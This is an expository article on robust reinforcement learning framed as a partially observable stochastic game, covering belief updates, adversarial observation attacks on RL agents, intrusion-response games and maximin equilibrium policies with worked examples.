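# Robust reinforcement learning as a partially observable stochastic game, and why its policies can be too cautious

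## Reinforcement learning with hidden information and an opponent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for what to do in each situation. A policy that gets high reward in training can fail when conditions change, for example if a sensor drifts, a motor weakens, or somebody deliberately feeds the agent false readings. Robust reinforcement learning is the search for policies that still work well under such disturbances. One way to find them is to treat the source of the disturbance as a second player, an adversary, that tries to lower the agent's total reward. When the players do not see everything, the resulting model is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG).

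The partially observable stochastic game (POSG) extends two older models, both of which extend the Markov decision process. In *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis describe it as a stochastic game with part of the state hidden, and equally as a single-agent problem with hidden state, extended so that several players' actions affect what happens.

### The Markov decision process

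A Markov decision process (MDP) has one decision-maker, which always sees the current state. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each move, a starting distribution b₀ over the states, and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

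Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value V of heading right satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same calculation gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell, where a successful step leads to the middle cell.

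Each line of that calculation uses only the values of the cells within one step, so MDPs with few states take little computation to solve. The agent also needs no memory, because the current state contains all the information relevant to the future. An optimal policy can therefore assign one fixed action to each state.

### Hidden state and belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the state. After each action, the agent instead receives an observation o, with probability Z(o | s′, a) when action a has led to state s′. A single observation rarely identifies the state, so the policy is history-dependent, meaning that it chooses actions based on everything the agent has observed and done so far.

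Histories grow at every step. With a single decision-maker there is an exact way to compress them. The agent keeps a belief b, a probability for each state given the history, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts where the state has moved. The factor Z then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation more likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

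In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85% of the time. One "left" reading raises the agent's belief that the object is in the left room from 0.5 to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97. The agent can discard the readings and keep only the two rooms' probabilities, because nothing else in the history would improve its decisions. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. Beliefs form a continuum, so no table can list them all.

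The increase from 0.85 to 0.97 depends on the assumption that the sensor's errors have a known rate and affect each reading independently. That assumption is reasonable for electrical noise but much less so for a person tampering with the readings.

### A second player

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced a second decision-maker into an environment whose state changes. In the discounted form, both players see the state s and choose their actions, a₁ and a₂, simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine the players' rewards, R₁ and R₂, and the probability of the next state, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). The game is zero-sum if R₂ = −R₁, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. This is the natural case for robustness, because the adversary's only goal is to reduce the agent's reward.

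Why not fold the opponent into the environment and go on using an MDP? If the opponent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state, this works exactly. Averaging over its actions gives ordinary transition probabilities,

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the opponent's actions a₂,

and any method for a single agent will find the best reply. Garrido-Merchán points out that the argument breaks when the opponent is changing its policy as well, since the agent is then solving a problem that keeps moving. A worn bearing does not adjust to the agent's habits. An attacker may.

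When there is an opponent, a good policy may also need to randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who has worked it out, so a player has to randomise to be protected. Memory is still unnecessary in a discounted zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, because both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, provided those policies may randomise.

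### The partially observable stochastic game

Hiding the state from the players of a stochastic game gives the POSG. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it for any number of players. For two, it has these parts:

- a set of states S, with a starting distribution b₀;
- a set of actions for each player, A₁ and A₂;
- a set of observations for each player, O₁ and O₂;
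- the joint probability P(s′, o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂) of the next state and both observations, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward function for each player, R₁ and R₂;
- a horizon, which is the number of stages, or a discount factor γ if play has no fixed end.

At each stage the players act simultaneously, collect their rewards and receive their observations. Each player sees only its own observations (o₁ for player 1, o₂ for player 2) and its own past actions, and its policy maps this private history to an action or to probabilities over actions. Some versions also give each player an observation before the first move. The observation probabilities are joint because the players' observations may be correlated, for example when the same fog blocks both players' view.

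The details of the game vary between papers. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) let the players move in turn. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) adds public observations that both players receive. The players can also have different amounts of information. In *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of attacks on systems of several learned policies, the attackers have a partial view while their victims see the whole state.

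In a POMDP, the agent can summarize its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. This is not enough in a POSG, because to predict what comes next the agent must also predict the adversary's action, which depends on a history the agent has never seen. The agent therefore needs joint probabilities over the state and the adversary's history. The adversary's expectations about the agent's history also matter, as do the agent's expectations about those expectations, and so on. Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary is sufficient. Bernstein and colleagues handle the problem by extending the belief to cover the other players' future plans as well as the state.

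Suppose the two-room sensor has perfect hardware, but an adversary who knows the right room decides once, with probability 0.15, to falsify both readings. Each reading is still correct 85% of the time. But the second reading only repeats the first, so after two readings of "left" the correct belief is still 0.85. The correct belief therefore depends on the adversary's plan. An agent that used the POMDP formula would be overconfident, with a belief of 0.97, and it could not detect the mistake from its readings.

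### Two models that resemble it

If all players share one reward function, the POSG becomes a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Its other parts stay the same, but there is now a best joint policy, and the players must coordinate on it without seeing each other's observations. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, they do best to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for an average score of 0. If the penalty is only 2, each should follow its own signal, for an average of 5.36. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, and nobody is lying. In a zero-sum POSG, an opponent who gains when the agent believes a signal may have influenced that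 signal.

The other closely related approach is a robust objective with no explicit opponent. The designer specifies a set of values that the uncertain transition probabilities might take, then looks for the policy with the best worst case over that set. For example, two actions might each offer a prize of 10, where the first wins it with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 and the second with a probability of exactly 0.7. At the midpoint of its range, the first action is worth 7.5, which is more than the second action's 7. But its worst case is worth only 6, so the robust objective chooses the second action.

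Under suitable conditions, planning for the worst case is equivalent to playing against an opponent. Latha and colleagues prove that robust POMDPs and POSGs are equivalent when the uncertain probabilities can vary independently for each state-action pair and each set of possible values has finitely many corners. Any distribution in such a set is a mixture of its corners, so a second player can produce it by randomising over them. Their translation converts policies in both directions and preserves the whole distribution of the agent's reward, up to a constant rescaling.

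The two models differ mostly in what the designer has to specify. By itself, a worst case over a set of probabilities leaves open what the imagined opponent observes and whether it can react to the agent's latest move. A POSG is incomplete until both are specified, so Latha and colleagues give the environment in their robust POMDP its own observations.

### The sensor game

The following game is invented for illustration and small enough to work out by hand. An agent must get past an obstacle. Either the left or the right side is safe, with equal chance, and the agent cannot see which. A sensor reports the safe side, but an adversary who sees the true side falsifies the report with probability f. The agent can then follow the report, go against it, or take a detour that avoids the obstacle.

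| The agent's choice | Reward if the report is true | Reward if the report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the report | 10 | 0 |
| Go against the report | 0 | 10 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 6 |

The POSG version of the game has two stages. The adversary acts in the first and the agent acts in the second. The player who is not acting has a single dummy action, "wait".

| Part of the POSG | In the sensor game |
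|---|---|
| States | Left safe or right safe, each before and after the report |
| Starting distribution | Probability ½ for each side, before the report |
| Adversary's actions | Pass the report on, or falsify it |
| Agent's actions | Go left, go right, or take the detour |
| Adversary's observation | The true side, before it acts |
| Agent's observation | The report, "left" or "right", after the adversary has acted |
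| Transitions and observations | The safe side never changes; the report names it if the adversary passes the report on, and names the other side if the adversary falsifies it |
| Agent's reward | 10 for going to the safe side, 0 for the other side, 6 for the detour |
| Adversary's reward | The negative of the agent's |
| Horizon | Two stages, with no discounting |

"Follow the report" is a policy, not an action, because it tells the agent to go left when it reads "left" and right when it reads "right". The adversary's policy is a single probability, f, because the rules here require it to use the same probability for both sides.

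If f were fixed and the agent knew it, there would be no second player, and the problem would be a POMDP with a noisy sensor. At f = 0.15, the agent would assign probability 0.85 to the reported side, as it does after one reading in the two-room example. The problem is a game because the adversary chooses f to hurt the agent. The agent cannot turn the report into a belief without some view of how the adversary plays.

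### Two complaints

Game theory's usual solution to such a problem is an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Writing about small poker games, Oliehoek and colleagues object that an equilibrium is hard to compute in general and that the resulting policy is "too conservative" because it does not exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

POSGs are widely criticized for being hard to solve. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) calls finding a reward-optimal policy in a POSG "notoriously hard" and describes realistic problems as largely intractable even for approximate methods. Even a POSG that describes a threat well is no use for defending against it if nobody can solve the game at a useful size.

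Conservatism would remain a concern even with unlimited computation. A poker player always has an opponent, but a deployed agent may run for months without meeting an attacker, and any reward it gives up as a precaution during that time is lost. In the sensor game, an agent that takes the detour when the report is accurate collects 6 instead of the 10 it would have received by following the report.

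## Representing an attacker as a player

A noise model fixes in advance how often a sensor is wrong. Suppose engineers test the sensor in the sensor game and find that 15% of its reports are false. An agent that follows every report then earns 8.5 on average, compared with 6 for taking the detour. The 15% figure is accurate for a faulty sensor, but an attacker can choose when to falsify reports. An attacker who learns that the agent always follows reports can falsify all of them, and the agent then earns 0.

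The same gap appears in simulated robots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained agents to move four simulated robots. They then altered the agents' readings with either random noise or an adversary that had learned which alterations hurt each agent most. Both had the same perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change they could make to any reading in one step.

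| Simulated body | Budget ε | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, random noise | Reward, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | −660 |

Noise reduced the Ant agent's reward by about 7%, while the adversary, with the same budget, made the agent move in the wrong direction. The adversary's figures are the lowest over several training settings, which suits a worst case but makes the comparison with noise slightly uneven.

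In a POMDP, the observation probabilities do not depend on the agent's policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) argues that a POMDP therefore cannot describe a worst-case attacker. The attacker's policy may change when the agent's does, as *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) explains. A POSG can represent this because its observation probabilities also depend on the attacker's action.

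### Where an attacker can interfere

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four exchanges between the agent and its environment. The environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker may be able to corrupt any of these, which gives four attack surfaces. In a POSG, each corruption is an action a₂ in the adversary's action set A₂, and it takes effect through the parts of the model that depend on a₂.

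| Attack surface | What the adversary replaces | Where it enters the POSG |
|---|---|---|
| State | The true state | The next-state part of P, and everything that follows from the state |
| Observation | What the agent perceives | The o₁ part of P |
| Action | The action the environment carries out | The next-state part of P, and R₁ |
| Reward | The reward the agent receives | R₁ |

A state attack changes the world itself, for example by moving an obstacle, and can leave the agent worse off even if it perceives the new situation correctly. An observation attack changes only what the agent perceives, so it can do harm only by causing the agent to choose a worse action. The adversary in the sensor game makes this kind of attack. In an action attack, the agent perceives the situation correctly and chooses well, but the environment carries out a different action.

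When an attacker corrupts the reward, McMahan and colleagues count the corrupted reward as the agent's payoff. This suits a case such as a stolen payment. It fits less well when the attacker falsifies the score an agent is still learning from, because the designer cares about the true reward. In that case, R₁ should keep the true reward, and the false score should be one of the agent's observations.

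*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the adversary a similarly wide reach, from the observation function to the transition probabilities.

The designer must also specify what the adversary can see, what it can change and by how much. This threat model fixes the adversary's observations O₂ and limits its actions A₂ in the POSG. McMahan and colleagues let the limits depend on the situation because, for instance, a false camera image may have to resemble the true one to escape notice.

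They compare three of the attack surfaces on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one, earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal, and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. Its best policy earns 3. The adversary can act only in two unguarded regions, and the agent's usual route passes through one of them. The best observation attack lowers the return to −100 by tricking the agent into lava, and the best action attack lowers it to −160 by forcing the agent in. The best state attack lowers it only to 0, because an agent moved into lava walks straight out again. An agent that expects attacks still earns 3, but only because this grid has an equally short, safe route between the two regions.

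### The adversary's problem when the agent's policy is fixed

Suppose the agent follows a fixed, memoryless policy π, and the adversary attacks only its observations. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP:

- The state is the true state s, which the adversary can see.
- An action is a false state ŝ to show the agent, chosen from an allowed set B(s).
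- The transition probabilities average over the agent's possible reactions: p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).
- The reward is the negative of the agent's reward, averaged in the same way.

With π fixed, averaging over the agent's actions makes the agent part of the adversary's environment, just as a fixed opponent can be made part of the agent's. If there are finitely many states and actions, the adversary therefore has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. The agent's expected total reward under the optimal attack is the worst-case return of π.

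McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to all four attack surfaces. Their adversary makes up to four decisions in each time step, so the state of its MDP also records what has happened so far within that step. They replace the discount factor γ with γ^(1/4), so that four decisions together discount later rewards by γ. The enlarged MDP is only polynomially bigger than the original problem, so an optimal attack can be computed in polynomial time. If the adversary can alter rewards, the proof also requires that there be only finitely many possible reward values.

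An agent with memory makes the adversary's problem larger, because the adversary must also track what the agent remembers. The computation stays polynomial in the size of the agent's policy, but a policy that lists a response to every possible history can be very large.

Designers can use this reduction to test a policy before anyone attacks it. The test is exact if the environment is small enough to solve. For larger environments, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network as the adversary, as they did for the simulated robots. This is still a demanding test, but the network may miss the worst attack, so the policy's true worst-case return could be lower than the one the network finds.

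### The agent's problem when the adversary is fixed

Suppose the adversary follows a fixed rule ν(ŝ | s), the probability of showing ŝ when the true state is s, and the agent chooses its policy. The false states are then observations with known probabilities, Z(ŝ | s) = ν(ŝ | s). Zhang and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that the agent's problem is a POMDP. Han and colleagues show that it becomes a Dec-POMDP when there are several agents that share a reward.

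Because the agent faces a POMDP, its best policy usually depends on its history. A single false position could have come from any of several neighbouring cells, but an agent that remembers its earlier readings and moves can rule some of those cells out.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary can shift the agent's perceived position by one cell. They gave the agent a table of actions that is exactly optimal without an adversary, so no neural-network error was involved. The optimal attack made this agent run into a trap repeatedly. They then kept the adversary fixed and used a POMDP solver to find a policy for the agent to use against it. That policy needs only eight memory states and earned close to the maximum reward.

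That policy is a best response, meaning it does best against one fixed opponent. If the adversary learned about the new policy, it could look for a different attack. Memory alone does not solve the problem either. The researchers trained two agents on HalfCheetah without an adversary, one memoryless and one with a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next. Under the worst attack they found, the recurrent agent scored −886 and the memoryless agent scored −660.

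### False states within a budget

The model behind these results is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is an MDP with one addition, a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show when the true state is s. For numerical readings, B(s) usually contains every state within the perturbation budget:

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i}

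At each step, the adversary observes the true state s and chooses ŝ from B(s). The agent observes only ŝ and acts on it, and the environment then transitions from s. This interaction is a POSG with zero-sum rewards.

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, one deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state. The 2020 paper proves that in an SA-MDP, a memoryless policy that randomises may beat every deterministic one, and there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state.

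The proof uses three states arranged in a ring, S₁ → S₂ → S₃ → S₁. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total. The adversary can show the agent any state at any time. The table gives worst-case returns by starting state.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
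|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row earns 100 from every state when there is no adversary. The adversary defeats it completely by showing S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃. The adversary cannot mislead the policy in the bottom row, because that policy's actions do not depend on the observed state.

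No memoryless policy is best in all three columns. To be sure of 100 from S₂, the agent must always stay, whatever state it sees, because otherwise the adversary could show it a state in which it sometimes moves. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from S₁, where even tossing a coin earns 50.

Memory can remove the difficulty in this example. An agent that knows it starts in S₁ can ignore its observations, move once and then stay forever, for a return of 100. The best memoryless policy from S₁ moves with probability about 0.1 whatever the observation, which guarantees a return of only about 61.

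If the agent does not know where it will start, the designer can maximise the worst-case return averaged over the starting distribution. Han and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy achieving this maximum exists if there are finitely many states and actions. In the ring, if all three starting states are equally likely, always staying achieves the maximum average of 66.7. An adversary that shows the same state at every step can prevent any memoryless policy from averaging more than that.

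*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes memoryless policies. It instead lets policies depend on the history, which is more natural for an agent that receives false readings.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that this difficulty rarely arises in practice. They restrict the adversary to showing the agent false states that have the same optimal action as the true one. Under this restriction, they prove that the optimal policy without an adversary is also the best robust policy, and that it needs neither memory nor randomness. They argue that only a tiny proportion of states in complex tasks violate the restriction. In their view, trained agents fail because training keeps a network's average error small but allows large errors at isolated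 states, which an adversary can seek out.

That is a plausible explanation for an image-reading agent that a few altered pixels can confuse. It does not explain the trap grid, where the agent had no network to confuse, or the sensor game, where every falsified report reverses the safe side. Even if the exceptional states are few, the agent may have to pass through them, so the designer has to check the restriction for each task.

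Zhang and colleagues also prove a more general result in the 2020 paper. The loss from the worst attack is at most α times the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in a false state that the adversary could show. The bound is therefore lower for an agent that behaves similarly in similar states. But α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, or about 19,800 in the ring example. No policy there can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities differ by less than about 0.005. The result gives a reason to train for consistent behaviour, but the bound is weak when the agent plans far ahead.

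### Why defence is harder to compute than attack

In the two reductions, the adversary sees everything and solves an MDP, while the agent has to solve a POMDP even if it knows exactly how the adversary behaves, which it normally does not.

McMahan and colleagues begin with a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other replies after seeing it. The agent commits to π, and the adversary chooses from BR(π), its set of best responses to π. The agent's problem is to find

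max over π of min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν)

where V₁ is the agent's expected total reward. The minimum means that if the adversary has several equally good replies, the agent prepares for the most damaging one.

They then turn this into a partially observable turn-based stochastic game, a POSG in which only one player acts at a time. The adversary may alter the state and then the observation. The agent sees the possibly false observation and chooses an action. The adversary may then alter the action and the reward, and the next time step begins. Each time step has five decision points, so the game's discount factor is γ^(1/5). If the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, an equilibrium of this game gives an optimal defence.

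Computing that defence is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as many problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. This remains true even if the designer accepts an approximate answer and considers only memoryless policies. McMahan and colleagues derive the result from the second reduction, in which even replying to one known attack means solving a POMDP.

The hardness comes from false observations. If the agent sees the true state and the adversary attacks only states, actions or rewards, an optimal defence against a purely hostile adversary can be computed in polynomial time. With a fixed number of steps, this holds whatever the adversary's goal. The method works backwards from the last step, computing the adversary's best reply to each action the agent might take and then selecting the action with the best outcome for the agent. This requires the same condition on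 reward values as before.

Besides removing one kind of attack, protecting a sensor's readings may therefore turn an intractable defence problem into a manageable one.

### A network defender who sees only alerts

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) applies the model to an organisation's computer network. The agent is a defender who must keep services running for clients and stop intrusions. It sees alerts from intrusion-detection software but cannot tell for certain whether anyone has broken in, because ordinary clients also trigger alerts.

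The game is zero-sum and has three states: no intrusion, intrusion in progress, and game over. At every step, each side chooses to continue or to "stop". The attacker's first stop begins the intrusion and its second ends it. The defender has a limited number of stops, each of which is a defensive measure. In the test network it has seven, the first of which revokes user certificates and the last of which blocks all outside access, including the clients'. The defender receives a reward for acting during an intrusion, and a penalty for acting when there is none and for every step in which it leaves an intrusion alone.

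The attacker is assumed to see everything, including the alerts and the defender's past actions. It can therefore work out exactly what the defender believes, which simplifies the problem of beliefs about beliefs in a general POSG. Given the attacker's strategy, the defender can summarise its history as one number, the probability that an intrusion is in progress.

As with the two-room sensor, the correct probability depends on how the attacker plays. Suppose the defender is sure there was no intrusion a moment ago, then sees an alert that is four times as likely during an intrusion as without one. If the attacker starts with probability 0.1 at each step, the defender's belief that there is an intrusion should rise to 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. If the attacker starts with probability 0.5, it should rise to 0.8, which could justify acting on an alert that the defender would otherwise wait out.

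Here too, the defender solves a POMDP against a fixed attacker, and the attacker solves an MDP against a fixed defender. Hammar and Stadler prove that if higher alert levels point more strongly to an intrusion, the defender's best response is to act once its belief in an intrusion passes a threshold. The threshold never falls as the defender uses up its measures, so blocking the whole network requires at least as much confidence as any earlier step. If, in addition, the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief rises, the attacker's best response also has thresholds. The attacker delays or breaks off an intrusion when the defender is too likely to act.

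Later work keeps this structure. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) also models a defender who sees alerts and an attacker who sees everything. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats intrusion response as a worst-case problem in which both sides receive the observations.

### Is a game the right model?

The argument for using a game assumes that attackers respond to the defence. McMahan and colleagues argue that building a defence for one known attack leads to a cycle in which each new defence prompts a new attack. An attacker could also mislead the defender about its methods to provoke a poor defence. Many attackers do not optimise, however. Some run the same script against every target, and if the defender knows how the script behaves, a POMDP gives a better policy than a game. Preparing for an optimal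 attacker is still safe, because a suboptimal attacker cannot do more damage than an optimal one. The drawback is that the agent may miss rewards that it could have collected against a suboptimal attacker.

The two sides also know different things. The network attacker knows whether it has broken in, but the defender has to infer it. In practice, the defender may not know what the attacker can see. Overestimating what the attacker sees is safe, because an attacker can always ignore information. Hammar and Stadler, for example, give the attacker complete information. The danger is in underestimating it, since the model may then leave out strategies that the attacker has.

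Finally, actions reveal information. An intrusion changes the pattern of alerts, so an attacker has a reason to wait, act quietly or withdraw. If neither side's behaviour could affect what the other learned or did, a game would add little to a model that treats the attacker as random noise.

These premises do not require the attacker to want the opposite of what the agent wants. A thief, for example, wants money and may not care whether the network stays up. McMahan and colleagues give the adversary its own reward function. It can, for example, be set so that the adversary receives a reward whenever the agent takes the action the adversary prefers. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise gives a car's adversary a separate reward. Is a zero-sum game still useful if the designer has misjudged the attacker's aims?

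It is, because its guarantee does not depend on those aims. Let N be the set of adversary policies that the threat model allows, and let J(π, ν) be the agent's expected total reward when the agent follows π and the adversary follows ν. A maximin policy π* is one with the highest worst-case return. If that return is v, then

J(π*, ν) ≥ v for every ν in N.

This guarantee does not depend on the adversary's reward function. Whatever the attacker wants, they must choose some policy in N, and the agent then earns at least v on average. Knowing the attacker's aims can raise the guarantee, because the designer can rule out attacks the attacker has no reason to make. But a policy that relies on this knowledge loses its protection if the knowledge is wrong.

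The attacker's abilities, on the other hand, determine N. Suppose the designer of the sensor game believes the adversary can falsify at most 30% of reports. Following every report then guarantees 7, more than the detour's 6, and is the maximin policy. The guarantee holds whether the adversary wants to cause a crash or to test its equipment. But if the adversary can in fact falsify every report, the agent may earn 0.

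In Hammar and Stadler's intrusion game, the attacker chooses when to start and stop but follows a predefined script during the intrusion. Their guarantee therefore covers an attacker who times its actions well, but not one who changes its methods once inside. Giving the modelled attacker every conceivable ability is not a good solution either, since McMahan and colleagues warn that even an optimal defence may be useless against an attacker who is too powerful. They recommend better detection, which reduces what an attacker can do without being caught.

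## Equilibrium policies: what they guarantee and what changes them

A maximin policy guarantees the agent a minimum return, whatever the adversary's goal. The size of that guarantee and the policy that achieves it depend on what each player knows when it acts and on whether the adversary can change its choices later. In one small example from the literature, the agent can guarantee a return of 150 if the adversary acts without seeing the agent's move, but only 30 if the adversary sees the move first.

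### Value, equilibrium and exploitability

As before, J(π, ν) is the agent's expected total reward and N is the set of adversary policies that the threat model allows. Two numbers describe what each player can enforce:

lower value = max over π of min over ν in N of J(π, ν)

upper value = min over ν in N of max over π of J(π, ν)

*Partially Observable Discrete-time Discounted Markov Games with General Utility* (2022) uses the following terms. The lower value is the highest return the agent can guarantee, and a maximin policy is one that guarantees it. The upper value is the lowest return the adversary can hold the agent to. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, and if they are equal, the value of the game is the number they share, v.

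Some games have no value unless the players may randomise. In matching pennies for a stake of 1, a player who must pick a fixed side can guarantee a payoff of only −1, while an opponent who must also pick a fixed side can limit that player's payoff only to +1. If both may toss coins, both limits are 0.

In symbols, an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of policies (π*, ν*) that satisfies

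J(π, ν*) ≤ J(π*, ν*) ≤ J(π*, ν) for every π and every ν in N.

The left-hand inequality rules out a gain for the agent from switching policy, and the right-hand one rules out a gain for the adversary.

In a zero-sum game, equilibrium policies and maximin policies are the same. By the right-hand inequality, π* guarantees the agent at least J(π*, ν*), so the lower value is at least J(π*, ν*). By the left-hand inequality, ν* limits the agent to at most J(π*, ν*), so the upper value is at most J(π*, ν*). Since the lower value cannot exceed the upper value, both equal J(π*, ν*). Conversely, if the game has a value and both players have policies that achieve it, any pair of such policies is an equilibrium. An agent with a maximin policy therefore does not have to guess which equilibrium its opponent is playing.

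In a Stackelberg game, the agent commits to a policy first, and a zero-sum adversary replies by minimising J. The agent's Stackelberg equilibrium policy is therefore also a maximin policy. If the game has a value, the agent does no worse by announcing its policy first.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard:

exploitability(π) = v − min over ν in N of J(π, ν)

It is zero for a maximin policy and positive for any other. The formula requires v, which is often unknown. Adding the adversary's own shortfall, max over π′ of J(π′, ν) − v, makes v cancel out:

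max over π′ of J(π′, ν) − min over ν′ in N of J(π, ν′)

Computing this total requires only a best response to each of the two policies. If the total is 0.1, neither player is more than 0.1 from its optimum.

### The solution of the sensor game

Suppose the adversary in the sensor game falsifies each report with probability f. Following the report then earns 10(1 − f) on average, going against it earns 10f, and the detour earns 6. Any other policy earns the same as some mixture of these three. For example, always going left earns 5, the same as following the report half the time and going against it the other half.

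The agent can earn more than 6 by following the report if f is below 0.4, or by going against it if f is above 0.6. When f is from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent can earn at most 6, so the upper value is 6.

Now suppose the agent follows with probability x, goes against the report with probability y, and otherwise takes the detour. The adversary does the most damage by falsifying everything if x is larger than y, and nothing if y is larger. The agent's worst-case return is therefore

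6(1 − x − y) + 10 × min(x, y).

The smaller of x and y is at most half their sum, so this return is at most 6 − (x + y). It reaches 6 only if x and y are both zero. The game's value is 6, and the agent's only maximin policy is to take the detour every time.

| The agent's policy | Most damaging f | Worst-case return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Follow or detour with equal probability | 1 | 3 | 3 |
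| Choose a side by tossing a coin | Any | 5 | 1 |
| Always detour | Any | 6 | 0 |

The detour paired with any f from 0.4 to 0.6 is an equilibrium. At f = 0.4, following the report also earns 6, so it is a best response to that adversary. But it is not an equilibrium policy, because the adversary could then raise f to 1. A best response to an equilibrium adversary is therefore not necessarily a safe policy.

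The equilibrium concepts give different policies when the adversary's reward is not the exact negative of the agent's. Suppose that falsifying a report also reduces the adversary's reward by 5. In the only Nash equilibrium, the agent follows the report half the time and detours otherwise, the adversary falsifies 40% of reports, and the agent earns 6. An agent that can commit in advance does better by following the report 49% of the time. Falsifying a report then gains the adversary 4.9, less than the penalty of 5, so the adversary leaves the reports alone and the agent earns 7.96. The maximin policy is still the detour, which guarantees 6. The committed agent has no such guarantee, and if falsifying turns out to carry no penalty, its return falls to 3.06.

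### What the guarantee leaves out

The value v is only a guaranteed minimum, and another policy may do much better against the adversary that the agent actually meets. The equilibrium condition only requires π* to be a best response to ν*, and a real opponent may not play ν*. For example, if a clumsy adversary falsifies 90% of the reports, an agent that knows this can earn 9 by doing the opposite of what they indicate, while the detour still earns 6. This loss of reward is most concerning when there is no attacker.

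The guarantee also applies to the average, not to each run. If the detour gave a reward of 4 instead of 6, the maximin policy would be to choose a side by tossing a coin, which guarantees 5 on average but leaves half of all runs with nothing. A designer who cares about bad runs can change the objective. Latha and colleagues define the value for any measure that depends only on the probability distribution of the reward. One such measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average reward over a chosen fraction of runs with the worst outcomes. Over the worst tenth of runs, the coin toss averages 0 and the detour 4, so this measure would favour the detour.

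### Uncertain probabilities as an opponent

Planning for the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities leads to the same kind of game. In a robust MDP, an imagined opponent called nature picks the probabilities from this uncertainty set that are worst for the agent. A robust POMDP adds hidden state.

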